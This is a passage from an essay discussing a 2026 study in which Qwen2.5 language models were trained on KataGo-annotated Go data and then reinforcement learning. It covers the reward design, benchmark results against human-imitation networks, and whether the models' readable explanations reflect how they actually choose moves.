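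### Language models that play Go

Go also allows a direct experiment, because a language model can learn the game by imitation and then continue with reinforcement learning. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* with two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and called the result LoGos. They note that other researchers had already used templates to teach language models chess strategies generated by strong programs.

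LoGos learned from 100,000 examples of Go commentary and about 10 million positions from games by professionals and strong amateurs. For each position, KataGo supplied up to ten candidate moves, with their likely continuations and chances of winning. A template turned this into a written analysis that compared several moves and chose the best. The team added worked solutions to math and programming problems so that the models would learn to reason at length.

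In the reinforcement learning stage, the models predicted a move and the chance of winning after it. KataGo's top-ranked move earned a reward of up to 1, the second and third up to 0.8, and the fourth to tenth up to 0.6. Any other move earned 0.1 if the answer had the right format. The reward fell if the model misjudged the chance of winning. For moves below the top rank, it also fell if the move reduced that chance. The models did not train by playing games, so they never received a reward for winning.

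The test used 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates. For comparison, the team ran KataGo's human-imitation network at ranks from 18 kyu (beginner) to 9 dan (top amateur or professional).

| Player | Chose one of KataGo's candidates |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested | 34.3% |
| Imitation of 18-kyu players | 67.4% |
| Imitation of 1-dan players | 79.7% |
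| Imitation of 9-dan players | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% |
| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the LoGos models scored between 60% and 70%. Models that started reinforcement learning without first training on the Go data never reached the level of the 18-kyu imitation. As in StarCraft, reinforcement learning worked only after the program had learned some basics.

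The larger model's lead over the 9-dan imitation is 8 positions in 1,000, less than the margin of error. The test also favours LoGos, because LoGos was rewarded for agreeing with KataGo, whereas the imitation network learned to predict human moves. Simulated beginners score 67%, so the test is probably not very demanding either.

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues did not measure how humanlike LoGos's moves were before or after reinforcement learning. Human play also shaped the starting models less than the use of human games and commentary suggests. The positions came from human games, but the models learned to recommend moves chosen by KataGo, which learned mainly by self-play. Reinforcement learning then pushed the models further towards KataGo's preferences. Closer agreement with KataGo could come with more agreement with professionals, since professionals and KataGo often choose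 the same moves, but it could also come with less.

One part of the study bears on whether readable reasoning shows that a model still thinks like its human sources. Strong amateur players reviewed 226 of LoGos's answers and judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 125 of the explanations. In 37 cases they judged the move right and the explanation wrong. LoGos had learned to choose KataGo's moves and explain them in the language of human commentary, but its explanations often failed to give a good reason for the move. Some of these errors may just be misuses of Go's more than 600 terms. Still, a readable chain of thought is weaker evidence of a human-like decision than Byrnes's argument needs, at least in a game where the reward depends only on the move and the predicted chance of winning.

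Researchers already have what they need for a proper test of erasure. They could first train a language model on the moves people actually played in those games, instead of KataGo's choices. They could then apply the same reinforcement learning and, at several points during it, use the human-imitation network to estimate how likely a 9-dan player would be to choose the model's moves. Positions with several good moves would be the most informative, because a change of preference there could not be explained as the model correcting a mistake.
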